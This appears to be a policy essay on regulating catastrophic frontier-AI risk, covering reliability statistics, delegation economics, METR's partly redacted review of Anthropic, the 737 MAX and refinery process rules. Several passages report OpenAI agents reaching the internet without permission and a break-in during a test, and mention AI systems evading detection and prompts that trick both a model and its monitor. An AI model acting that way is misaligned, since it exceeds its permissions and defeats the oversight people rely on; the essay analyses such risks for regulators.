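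In older kinds of engineering, designers can justify such a strong prior by relying on well-tested theory, making a structure stronger than its normal load requires, and changing a trusted design a little at a time. Littlewood and Strigini argue that these sources of confidence are weaker for software, which fails from particular, non-obvious combinations of events rather than from excessive load. Gradual change is the most promising of the three for AI, since developers often release a model that improves on the previous one. But each version would have to stay in use long enough to build a convincing record, and frontier developers replace their models much too quickly for that.

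Another possible basis is a claim that the model cannot do the harm at all, which is how Buhl and colleagues build their sketch. In their 2011 paper, Littlewood and Strigini distinguish evidence that a system is free of faults from evidence that it fails at some low rate. Evidence of the first kind doesn't require millions of years of observation, but it does require a great deal of confidence. Suppose experts are 99% sure that a model is too weak to help anyone kill 1,000 people. There is still a 1% chance that they are wrong, so the model meets the one-in-ten-million threshold only if its yearly risk in that case is below one in 100,000. The experts would have to defend that figure too, even though it applies to a model whose abilities they had misjudged.

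### Counting precursors

If catastrophes are too rare to count, an alternative is to count precursors, which are much more common. Suppose an industry has ten precursors a year for ten years and none becomes a catastrophe. By the rule of three, those 100 precursors give an upper bound of 3% on the chance that any one of them escalates. At ten precursors a year, the upper bound on the yearly rate of catastrophe is 0.3.

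Ignoring the precursors and counting ten years without a catastrophe also gives 3/10, or 0.3. The number of precursors doesn't affect the result. With n precursors a year for T years, the bound for each precursor is 3/(nT), and multiplying by n to get a yearly rate gives 3/T. More precursors mean a tighter bound on each but also more opportunities for disaster, so the two effects cancel.

Precursors add information when someone can test the remaining safeguards separately. Suppose two safeguards stand between a precursor and a catastrophe, and each passes 30,000 realistic tests without failing. The upper bound on each one's failure rate is then one in 10,000. If they fail independently, they fail together at most about once in 100 million precursors. At ten precursors a year, that meets the threshold of one in ten million, and a developer could run that many tests.

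That result assumes that the two safeguards fail independently. If one precursor in 100,000 exploited a weakness that both safeguards shared, the yearly risk would be at least one in 10,000, a thousand times the threshold. More likely than not, all those tests would have missed the weakness.

Butler and Finelli give a similar warning about aircraft software, which engineers hoped to make more reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program and letting the versions vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two will fail together about once in ten billion hours. The true rate could be once in ten million hours, and a century of testing would probably still reveal no joint failure. Butler and Finelli also describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that the versions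 failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that causes one team's program to fail is more likely to cause another's to fail.

Safeguards on AI could easily share weaknesses in this way. A prompt that tricks a model into helping with a weapon may also trick a second model that screens its answers, especially if the two were trained on similar data. Similarly, Jackson and colleagues note that if an attacker's model is useful for writing malicious software, it is probably useful for evading detection too. Some safeguards also belong to other organisations. Hugging Face's own detection ended the July 2026 break-in, and OpenAI could not have included that detection in its tests.

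British nuclear regulators have dealt with this uncertainty by capping the reliability that anyone can claim for safety-critical software. Littlewood and Strigini report a guideline under which nobody may assume that such software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good the evidence looks. A designer who needs a lower failure rate has to add a separate safety mechanism. An AI regulator could similarly cap the reliability that can be claimed for any one filter or monitor in a safety case, though it would still have to judge whether the additional safeguard was really separate.

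Precursors are more useful for disproving claims of safety than for establishing them. If a developer claims that its test environment will fail once in a million runs and it fails in the first month, the claim is almost certainly wrong. But the record has to contain the right events. A refinery's rate of minor injuries, for example, is a poor guide to its risk of explosion. Jackson and colleagues say that AI near misses are not well documented. Participants in their workshop suggested a reporting channel run by a trusted body outside both government and industry. They based the idea on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which they described as a response to companies' reluctance to share data directly with regulators.

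### Outcome rules and liability

If the law bans catastrophes, a regulator who waits for one before enforcing the ban acts too late to prevent it. If the law instead sets a maximum probability of catastrophe, a firm whose risk is ten thousand times that limit will probably look compliant throughout the career of the official who supervises it, because no catastrophe is likely to happen in that time. The usual remedy is to make firms pay for the harm they cause, in the hope that they will take precautions.

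The economist Steven Shavell examined when liability works in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability has an advantage where firms know more about their risks than regulators do, because a firm facing the full cost of an accident has reason to use what it knows. It is weak where the harm could exceed the firm's assets, because the firm has no financial reason to worry about damage beyond what it could pay. Frontier AI developers know more about their risks than regulators do, which is an argument for liability as well as for process rules. But the harm they cause could also exceed their assets, which is an argument against relying on liability.

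Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer can lose no more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $100 million a year. It would therefore reject a safeguard that cost $200 million a year and removed the risk completely, even though the safeguard would prevent five times its cost in expected harm. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap if an insurer with enough capital were willing to cover the risk and could price it.

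Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators could use a developer's safety case to decide, after harm occurs, whether the developer was negligent. This would make it easier to assign blame, but it would not give the developer more money to pay damages.

Rarity is much less of a problem for outcome rules that target common events. A regulator can forbid unauthorised internet access during a test, or the release of a model that scores above a set mark, and can observe whether a firm complied. It cannot observe how much the rule reduces the risk of catastrophe. Method rules have the same limit, since an inspector can check that a developer has installed a filter and measure how many dangerous requests it blocks without learning how many catastrophes it prevents. The second premise therefore rules out enforcement that waits for catastrophes, but leaves these narrower rules available.

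### How rarity hides which processes work

Process rules do not fully avoid the measurement problem. An inspector can review how a firm manages risk without measuring the risk itself, but someone still has to know which ways of managing it are good. Counting catastrophes would be a slow way to find out. Suppose ten developers follow a poor process and each has a 1% chance of catastrophe a year, while ten others follow a good process that cuts the chance to 0.1%. It would take 30 years for the chance of at least one catastrophe in the poor group to reach 95%, and by then the good group would have a 26% chance of at least one. At the much lower rates that safety cases aim for, no comparison of this kind is possible.

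A long run of successful projects also gives only limited assurance about the next one. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has met its reliability target in all n of its past uses. For an observer who started with no opinion about the method, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, there is still a one in twelve chance that the next product falls short. They consider even this optimistic, because it assumes that the new project resembles the old ones. The calculation also requires knowing that the earlier projects succeeded, and nobody knows this when success means an extremely low rate of catastrophe.

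Aviation regulators faced this problem and chose a process rule. The software standard for airliners set no numerical limit on software errors, on the grounds that no available method could estimate them with enough confidence. Instead, it gave guidance on good practice and documentation. Littlewood and Strigini summarised the reasoning critically, writing that since nobody can prove that the software meets the requirement, "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted."

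By 2011, Littlewood and Strigini found that others were using their argument to defend the standard. The defenders reasoned that if nobody could demonstrate the required reliability, regulators had been right to certify software without a demonstration. This closely resembles the argument in AI policy that rules should govern process because catastrophes are too rare to measure. Littlewood and Strigini reject the inference. Being unable to measure a result doesn't show that the recommended practices achieve it, and they found little hard evidence that those practices improve the chances of success. Engineers who used IEC 61508, a common international safety standard, had not even agreed on what following it allowed them to claim about a finished system. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard itself acknowledges that very high reliability is difficult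 to demonstrate by statistical testing. Littlewood and Strigini warned against a retreat into "compliance-based schemes" that give firms little incentive to learn.

Defenders of process rules can fairly reply that a practice may work even though nobody has proved that it does. Littlewood and Strigini agree that some complex software has turned out to be extremely reliable. Their example is the American telephone network, whose switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But engineers knew this only because very many switches had been in service, and the country could survive an outage and learn from it.

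The rarity of catastrophes is a problem for Schuett and colleagues' assumption that regulators can judge whether a company's practices are adequate. People usually become good at such judgements by finding out when they were wrong, but an official who approves safety cases for frontier models might retire without ever learning which approvals were mistakes. Officials can learn from smaller signs, such as whether staff act on alerts or whether outside testers find problems that the company missed, and a sensible process rule would ensure that this evidence is collected. The benefit of a fixed limit is just as hard to observe, though an inspector can at least see whether a firm has crossed it.

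### Estimating the risk without any events

Since 2025, several groups have tried to estimate catastrophic AI risks without waiting for data on catastrophes. Jackson and colleagues compare two of the leading methods. Their group includes developers of both, which gives their criticisms some credibility.

In one method, which Murray and colleagues published in 2025, analysts choose representative scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a type of attack. They divide each scenario into the number of attempts, the chance that each step succeeds, and the size of the harm. Historical data provide a baseline without AI. Experts then look at a model's scores on relevant tests and estimate how much the model would change each number. A computer draws thousands of random values from the experts' ranges and combines them into a range for the expected damage per year. In a companion study,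 Barrett and colleagues applied the method to cyberattacks and found that AI increased the risk across attack types, in some cases by making attackers more capable and in others by making them faster or allowing less skilled people to take part.

The other method, by Jackson and a partly different group, uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects in which the probability of each item depends on its causes. The network includes defences as well as the model's abilities, and it estimates the probability that an AI-enabled cyber threat crosses a set threshold, at which a regulator might require an audit or a pause. A standard network can't represent loops, such as attackers and defenders repeatedly adapting to one another, and the number of probabilities it needs can grow exponentially as analysts add detail.

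The shortage of events limits both methods. Analysts can check a model of flood risk against records of floods, but there are no AI catastrophes to check against. Jackson and colleagues also warn that a set of scenarios covers only part of what could go wrong, so many current estimates may be lower bounds. A lower bound cannot show a regulator that the risk is below some limit. Some groups have saved time by using language models in place of human experts, which means their risk estimates come from the same kind of system they are assessing.

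Analysts can partly check a risk model by varying its inputs to see which ones matter, or by comparing one step of a scenario with a controlled trial, such as a study of how much an AI model helps novice hackers. They can also build several risk models on different assumptions. Two of these may give very different estimates of the expected damage, yet both predict that one safeguard would reduce it more than another. Jackson and colleagues consider this agreement useful, and think rough or lower-bound estimates may be good enough for choosing priorities even where they are not good enough for enforcing a threshold.

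In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) concentrate on scenarios nobody has thought of yet. They argue that an analyst who looks only at past events will underestimate how often catastrophes occur. They propose that one team write detailed stories of catastrophes and that a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. The teams would repeat the exercise to imagine more and more of the possible events. Separating the two jobs should restrain exaggeration, because the underwriters can give a frightening story a very low probability.

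Their precedent is an American government programme that asks insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks. In one example, a car bomb containing 100 pounds of TNT spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, and insurers have to calculate their losses within the contaminated area. But insurers are mainly estimating what the attack would cost if it happened. The exercise gives much less support to the idea that underwriters can estimate the probability of an attack that has never occurred, which is so hard to estimate because such attacks are rare.

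Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no reality check" on the underwriters' figures. Their mathematical model includes errors in the estimated losses but assumes they average to zero. If the underwriters all shared a mistaken view of AI, further rounds would not correct it. The basic model also treats catastrophes as independent, but a newly discovered weakness could lead to several attacks in succession. An AI system acting to avoid detection might even favour actions missing from the published scenarios, so Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some scenarios secret.

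In Bayesian terms, all of these methods carefully construct a prior, and there will be almost no data to correct it. The result therefore depends heavily on who chooses the scenarios and the experts. Some workshop participants wanted developers to produce the baseline risk models and outside evaluators to be free to challenge those models using independent information. The participants also warned against letting the same organisation advise a developer and later audit it. A developer that builds its own risk model makes dozens of choices that no event is likely to contradict, and it has a financial interest in the result.

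## Delegating safety decisions to firms that know more and want something different

The third premise of the case for process rules is that outsiders can't estimate risks as well as developers can, because most of the expertise and information sits inside the firms. This makes a developer's financial interest in its own estimates matter more. Recent events support the premise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that anyone who looked only at publicly released models could argue that, apart from one jump, the rate of progress had not changed. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models made that argument untenable. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher outside the company, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, but METR studied Anthropic's internal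 data and estimated about 2 times.

But a regulator also needs to consider what a firm wants before leaving a decision to it. A developer that knows exactly how dangerous its model is may still release it too widely. Economists have studied this trade-off between better knowledge and different goals since the 1970s, mostly for managers and employees. Their simplest model shows how much discretion a better-informed party should get.

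### A model of delegation

Bengt Holmström posed the problem in his 1977 doctoral thesis and in *On the Theory of Delegation* (1984). In the standard version, applied to AI, someone has to decide how widely to deploy a developer's new model. The right level for society, x, lies between 0 (the most cautious deployment that could be right) and 1 (the widest). The developer knows x, but the regulator knows only that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The developer always prefers to exceed x by an amount b, its bias. The loss to society is the square of the gap between the chosen level and x, so one large mistake is worse than several small ones that add up to the same size.

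If the regulator fixes the level, its best choice is 1/2. The gap then ranges from 0 to 1/2, and the average loss is 1/12. If the developer has full discretion, it always chooses x + b, and the loss is b². Full discretion is therefore better than the fixed rule only when b² is less than 1/12, which means a bias below about 0.29.

The regulator can also let the developer choose any level up to a cap, c. The developer chooses x + b when that is below the cap, and otherwise chooses the cap. The average loss is then:

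b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3

As the cap c rises, this loss changes at the rate b² − (1 − c)². The rate is zero at c = 1 − b, which is the best cap for any bias b up to 1/2. With that cap, the loss falls to b² − (4/3)b³.

The developer wants to go beyond the cap whenever x is above 1 − 2b. In those cases, the regulator can infer only that x lies between 1 − 2b and 1, so its best guess at the right level is the midpoint, 1 − b, which is where the cap is set.

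| Firm's bias (b) | Loss under a fixed rule at 1/2 | Loss under full discretion | Best cap | Loss under the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.7 | 0.054 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.5 | 0.083 |

With a bias of 0.1, almost all the benefit comes from letting the developer use what it knows, and the cap reduces the remaining loss by only 13%. With a bias of 0.3, full discretion is slightly worse than the fixed rule, but discretion under a cap is 35% better than the fixed rule. With a bias of 0.5, the developer always reaches the cap, so the arrangement is equivalent to the fixed rule and the public gains nothing from the developer's knowledge. The best arrangement gives the developer discretion under a cap, and the cap tightens as the developer's interests diverge from the public's.

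This doesn't depend on every value of x being equally likely. *Relational delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2007) shows that when the bias is small, letting the agent decide anything below a threshold is optimal for any smooth distribution. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) treats the problem more generally and finds that giving the agent a single continuous range of choices is optimal when the two parties' preferences are sufficiently aligned. It applies the result to the regulation of a monopolist with private information.

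Their model rules out payments that depend on what the agent does. If the regulator could charge the developer for wider deployment, it could remove the bias and would not need a cap. For example, if the developer's loss is the squared distance between its deployment level and x + b, a charge of 2b per unit of deployment would lead it to choose exactly x. Liability for harm is an attempt at such a charge, but it fails for the largest harms because a developer cannot pay more than it is worth.

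### Where frontier AI departs from the model

The model assumes that the developer knows x, which is doubtful when neither the developer nor the regulator understands the hazard. Suppose the developer learns x with probability q and otherwise knows no more than the regulator. When it doesn't know x, it chooses 1/2 + b, which is worse than the regulator's choice of 1/2. The average loss under full discretion is then b² + (1 − q)/12, so discretion is better than the fixed rule only if b is below the square root of q/12. That limit is 0.29 if the developer always knows x, 0.20 if it knows x half the time, and 0.14 if it knows x a quarter of the time. The more ignorance the developer shares with the regulator, the less bias the public should tolerate, so the first premise of the case for process rules weakens the support that the third provides.

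The regulator must also know the bias to set the cap correctly. An AI regulator does not know it, and the bias presumably changes as competition intensifies or a company needs to raise money. A cap that is too loose is still better than no cap. Suppose the regulator sets the cap at 0.9, expecting a bias of 0.1, but the true bias is 0.3. The loss is 0.063, compared with 0.054 under the right cap and 0.090 under no cap. But a cap that is too tight can be worse than no cap. If the regulator sets the cap at 0.7 when the true bias is 0.1, the loss is 0.015, compared with 0.010 under no cap.

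A regulator that doesn't know a firm's bias should set a slightly tighter cap than the average bias would suggest, because large biases do disproportionate damage. If biases of 0.1 and 0.3 are equally likely, the best cap is 0.78, compared with 0.8 for the average bias of 0.2.

A stronger reason for strict limits is that deploying too widely is worse than deploying too cautiously. The basic model treats the two mistakes as equally bad when they are the same size. If deploying too widely is k times as bad, the best cap falls from 1 − b to 1 − b√k, as long as the bias b isn't too large. With a bias of 0.1 and k = 9, it falls from 0.9 to 0.7. So even a developer whose interests are close to the public's should face a fairly strict limit if deploying too widely could cause a catastrophe.

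A regulator of frontier AI also doesn't know the range of possible right levels. Suppose it thinks x could be as high as 1, but x never exceeds 0.6. A developer with a bias of 0.1 will then never go above 0.7, so a cap of 0.9 would have no effect, and the regulator could mistake the developer's compliance for good behaviour.

Finally, the regulator has to be able to see what the developer chose. A cap on deployment doesn't constrain uses that nobody outside the firm can observe. Regulators can see a public release, but a company can use a powerful model internally for months, and in OpenAI's July 2026 incident the dangerous activity took place during a test.

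Shared ignorance and asymmetric costs weaken the case for giving firms discretion. The regulator will find it hard to decide where to set the limit if it doesn't know the firm's bias or the range, and hard to enforce any limit if it can't observe the firm's action.

### Why a biased expert's reports lose detail

A regulator might try to avoid delegation by asking the developer for x and then making the decision itself. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analyzed this kind of exchange when nobody can check the expert's statements and lying carries no penalty.

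Suppose the bias is 0.1 and the regulator believes whatever number the developer reports. A developer with x = 0.4 will report 0.5, because that is the level it wants. If the regulator expects this and subtracts 0.1 from every report, the developer will add another 0.1, and so on, so no exact report is credible.

Vague reports can still be credible, however. Suppose the developer can report only "low" (x below 0.3) or "high" (x above 0.3), and the regulator responds with the midpoint of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. A developer with x = 0.25 wants a level of 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65. It truthfully reports "low" because exaggerating would push the regulator too far. But the regulator cannot distinguish a model that justifies a level of 0.35 from one that justifies 0.95.

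With a bias of 0.1, the firm's reports can distinguish at most two categories, and the average loss is 0.031, about three times the loss from letting the firm decide. Once the bias reaches 0.25, the reports convey no information, and the regulator might as well use the fixed rule. A regulator that keeps the formal decision but relies on the firm's reports can therefore do worse than one that delegates the decision.

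When a firm's statements can be checked, its silence counts against it, as Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed in 1981. The firm with the best results will publish them to stand out. The firm with the next best results must then publish too, or people will assume it has something worse to hide, and so on down to the worst. This reasoning fails when firms have a legitimate reason for silence. If a developer withholds test results, the public cannot tell whether it is hiding a danger or protecting a trade secret.

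### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's study of Anthropic shows how much of the detail a developer has can fail to reach the public. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company for eleven weeks, and they conducted about fifteen interviews. Anthropic also showed them its training compute, its unreleased models' test scores and its forecasts for a future model.

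METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. The main public evidence was that Anthropic's scores on an index combining test results had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models reduced the figure to 1.4.

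METR could publish its conclusions, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. This is plausible, since a method that doubles the pace of research would be very valuable to a competitor. But because the reason is plausible, readers can't draw conclusions from the fact that the evidence was removed. METR reduced the problem by listing important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers could then see how much they were missing, but not whether they would have interpreted it as METR did.

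METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations even for those who saw it, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also significantly uncertain.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but put the gain at less than a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a less definite private version. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

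The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety framework set its threshold for dramatic acceleration at 2. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained earlier rate, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company had updated this threshold since its previous report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, read the evidence in November as showing that Anthropic had crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that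 it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

Anthropic's public statement in August resembles one of Crawford and Sobel's vague reports, because readers learned only which side of a line the company put itself on. That loses the most information when the true value is close to the line. The resemblance doesn't prove that Anthropic was being strategic. It stated a reason for thinking the estimate too high, and it gave METR the less flattering version. A company that wanted to hide the problem could have refused METR access.

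METR's earlier work also somewhat supports the assumption that outsiders can judge a safety argument they could not have written. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey whose sample size, question wording and framing made it weak evidence about the overall risk. A competent official could learn to spot faults like these, but could not find them in an estimate of 1.97 that appears only in a private document the official hasn't seen.

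Readers also tend to discount a biased expert's true statements. Mowshowitz points out that people inside the companies had been warning publicly about fast progress for some time, but many outsiders were still surprised by METR's results. The outsiders had some reason to be sceptical, because a company raising money benefits from a reputation for fast progress.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

American aviation regulators have delegated safety judgements to manufacturers for decades on the grounds, similar to the third premise, that manufacturers have more engineers and know their designs better. When Boeing was developing the 737 MAX in the 2010s, about 1,500 of its employees belonged to a unit that checked designs on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). An FAA office of roughly 40 people oversaw them. Two of the new aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia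 in March 2019, killing 346 people.

In both crashes, a flight control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. In 2020 the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives published an investigation of how the aircraft had been approved. Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required that training. Boeing therefore had a strong financial reason to present MCAS as a minor change.

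Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and correct an MCAS failure within about four seconds. In 2012 one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to do so in a simulator and judged the outcome catastrophic. The House committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA about this result, although some employees who represented the FAA inside the company knew of it.

During development, Boeing gave MCAS much more power to move the tail and extended it to low speeds, but important FAA officials did not learn of the change. When Boeing settled a criminal case in 2021, it admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived an FAA group about the change. (A jury later acquitted the one pilot who stood trial.) The FAA group, which was responsible for training requirements, left MCAS out of its training report, and many pilots did not know that the program existed.

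Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Real authority tends to go to whoever has the information. The FAA had formal authority over the MAX throughout. But an official who knows only what the manufacturer reports will usually approve what the manufacturer proposes, so Boeing had much of the real authority.

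American airlines had an excellent safety record in the same period under the same system, which is a fair argument against abolishing delegation. Congress kept delegation, and Boeing kept most of its discretion. But a law passed in December 2020 prohibits the FAA from delegating certain decisions about critical systems until the agency itself has reviewed the assumptions about how pilots will react, where Boeing's bias had done the most damage.

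Better information would not have solved everything. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash happened about three months later.

### Whether governments can close the gap

Governments can gain expertise by spending money, though advocates of process rules often treat their lack of it as fixed. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, now tests frontier models itself. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes AISI's hardest cyber range so far, a simulated company network for a model to attack. AISI built the range with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gave it strong security controls and did not deliberately leave a way in.

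Two OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every run they completed. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports 12 runs for the stronger model. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because the network had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the results measure what the models can do rather than what the public could get them to do.

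A state body therefore established an important fact about two frontier models without relying on the developer's report. For a hazard that officials can test for this way, the third premise is much weaker than it was when Schuett and colleagues wrote that regulators had limited expertise and access.

Even so, Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the speed of progress caught AISI off guard. The first model to complete AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network did so only in April. Testing also needs the developer's cooperation, because only the developer can supply a model with its safeguards switched off. Officials learn little from testing a finished model about how the company uses its models internally or how quickly it is developing the next one. METR had to work inside Anthropic to study those questions.

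In October 2026, Anthropic made that kind of access a continuing arrangement. It wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026). Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can require redactions in narrow categories such as customer data and model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. The study that METR published in November had begun earlier and allowed redaction of any information that wasn't already public.

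Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that bank regulators station at the largest banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison. METR discloses that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify it. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and points out that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. The last objection is the most serious, because a bank cannot expel its examiners for an unwelcome finding. METR's willingness to criticise Anthropic in public is some evidence of independence, but a finding that threatened a major release would be a better test.

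OpenAI's version is narrower. In November 2026 it signed agreements with METR and three other organisations, each of which will investigate particular questions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Apollo Research, one of the evaluators, has six people at OpenAI for four months. It may not publish what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. This gives OpenAI somewhat less to gain from staying silent, in line with Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning.

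Public supervisors could have the same access, backed by law. Schuett and colleagues suggested placing regulators permanently in developers' offices, which has precedents in banking and nuclear power. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Such supervisors can demand almost any document, attend internal meetings and question staff throughout the year, so a firm has less chance to prepare for inspection than it would with an annual audit. Peter Wills, who has argued for supervising AI developers this way, would also let officials prohibit, delay or reverse a deployment. The cost would be manageable while only a few companies work at the frontier.

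Continuous supervision suits frontier AI partly because dangerous incidents can happen at any time. OpenAI's agents reached the internet without permission in May 2026, weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, and no product launch would have prompted an inspection. A resident supervisor with access to the monitoring records might have seen the pattern, though OpenAI's staff had the same records and missed it.

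Supervisors would still depend on the company in some ways. They would have far too much information to read, so they would rely on summaries that the company's staff prepare. Bank and nuclear supervisors have agreed measures of risk, such as the estimated frequency of damage to a reactor core, but AI has no equivalent. AI supervisors may also come to share the outlook of the company staff they work with every day, or hope for a job there. This can happen to any regulator, but it does more damage where officials have wide discretion. In the delegation model, the public would now be relying on a fairly well-informed official with a smaller bias instead of an informed firm with a large one. That is probably an improvement, but the official needs limits too.

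### How oversight can weaken a firm's own effort

Aghion and Tirole identified another disadvantage of a better-informed overseer. People have less reason to find things out when a superior is likely to know enough to overrule them, because they are less likely to be able to act on what they find.

Suppose, in a simple calculation based on their model, that a developer left to itself would investigate a question thoroughly enough to have an 80% chance of finding the answer. A supervisor may independently learn the answer, in which case it makes the decision. The developer's effort falls in proportion to its remaining chance of making the decision.

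| Chance that the supervisor learns the answer | Chance that the developer learns it | Chance that at least one of them does |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 80% |
| 20% | 64% | 71% |
| 50% | 40% | 70% |
| 80% | 16% | 83% |

A moderately capable supervisor makes it less likely that anyone learns the answer, because the developer puts in less effort, while a very capable one more than makes up for that lost effort. On these figures, a government that builds its expertise gradually could go through a period in which less is known overall than before.

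The public may still be better off during that period. It benefits more from what a supervisor knows than from what a biased firm knows, because the supervisor is more likely to use that knowledge in the public's interest. Developers also have to study their models in order to sell them, regardless of supervision. Supervision should discourage research most when the main use of that research is to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. A company that expects bad results to trigger an intervention may prefer not to run the experiment. A supervisor can respond by ordering specific tests, which works for hazards it has already thought of.

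Capped discretion deals with part of this problem. If the regulator commits not to interfere below the cap, the developer can act on what it discovers there and so has a reason to keep looking. That commitment is hard to keep. In the basic model, if a developer with a known bias of 0.1 chooses 0.6, it reveals that the right level is 0.5, and the regulator will be tempted to impose that level. If the regulator does so once, developers will start to hide what they know. At the cap, the developer has little reason to find out exactly how dangerous its model is, because the answer would not change what it is allowed to do.

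## Process safety management rules and the 2005 Texas City refinery explosion

American refineries and chemical plants have worked under a process rule since 1992, so there is a record of how large firms use this kind of discretion. The best-documented failure under the rule is the 23 March 2005 explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, which killed 15 people and injured 180.

The fullest account is the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). The board is a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but cannot issue fines. Its investigators held 370 interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. At the board's urging, BP appointed an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine all five of its American refineries. The Baker Panel (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007) did not look for the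 root causes of the explosion, but it found serious weaknesses at every refinery.

### What the standard requires

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates workplace safety in the United States. In 1985 and 1986 it inspected 40 chemical plants and concluded that checking them against its usual standards would not reveal the danger of a catastrophe, and that inspectors would have to look at how companies managed the plants as well as at their physical condition. In 1989 an explosion at a Phillips 66 plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 people, and the next year Congress told OSHA to write a rule. OSHA issued *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* in 1992. "Process" here means a chemical process such as distillation, although the standard is also a process rule.

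The standard covers sites that hold certain chemicals above set quantities, such as 10,000 pounds of flammable liquid or gas. The unit that exploded at Texas City held about 1.5 million pounds. The current text, in eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, has 14 elements:

| Element | Main duty of the employer |
|---|---|
| Employee participation | Consult workers and show them the hazard analyses |
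| Process safety information | Record the chemicals, the equipment and the safe operating limits |
| Process hazard analysis | Work out what could go wrong and control it |
| Operating procedures | Write instructions for every phase, including start-up |
| Training | Train operators, with a refresher at least every three years |
| Contractors | Warn contractors of hazards and control their presence near the process |
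| Pre-startup safety review | Check new or significantly modified facilities before chemicals go in |
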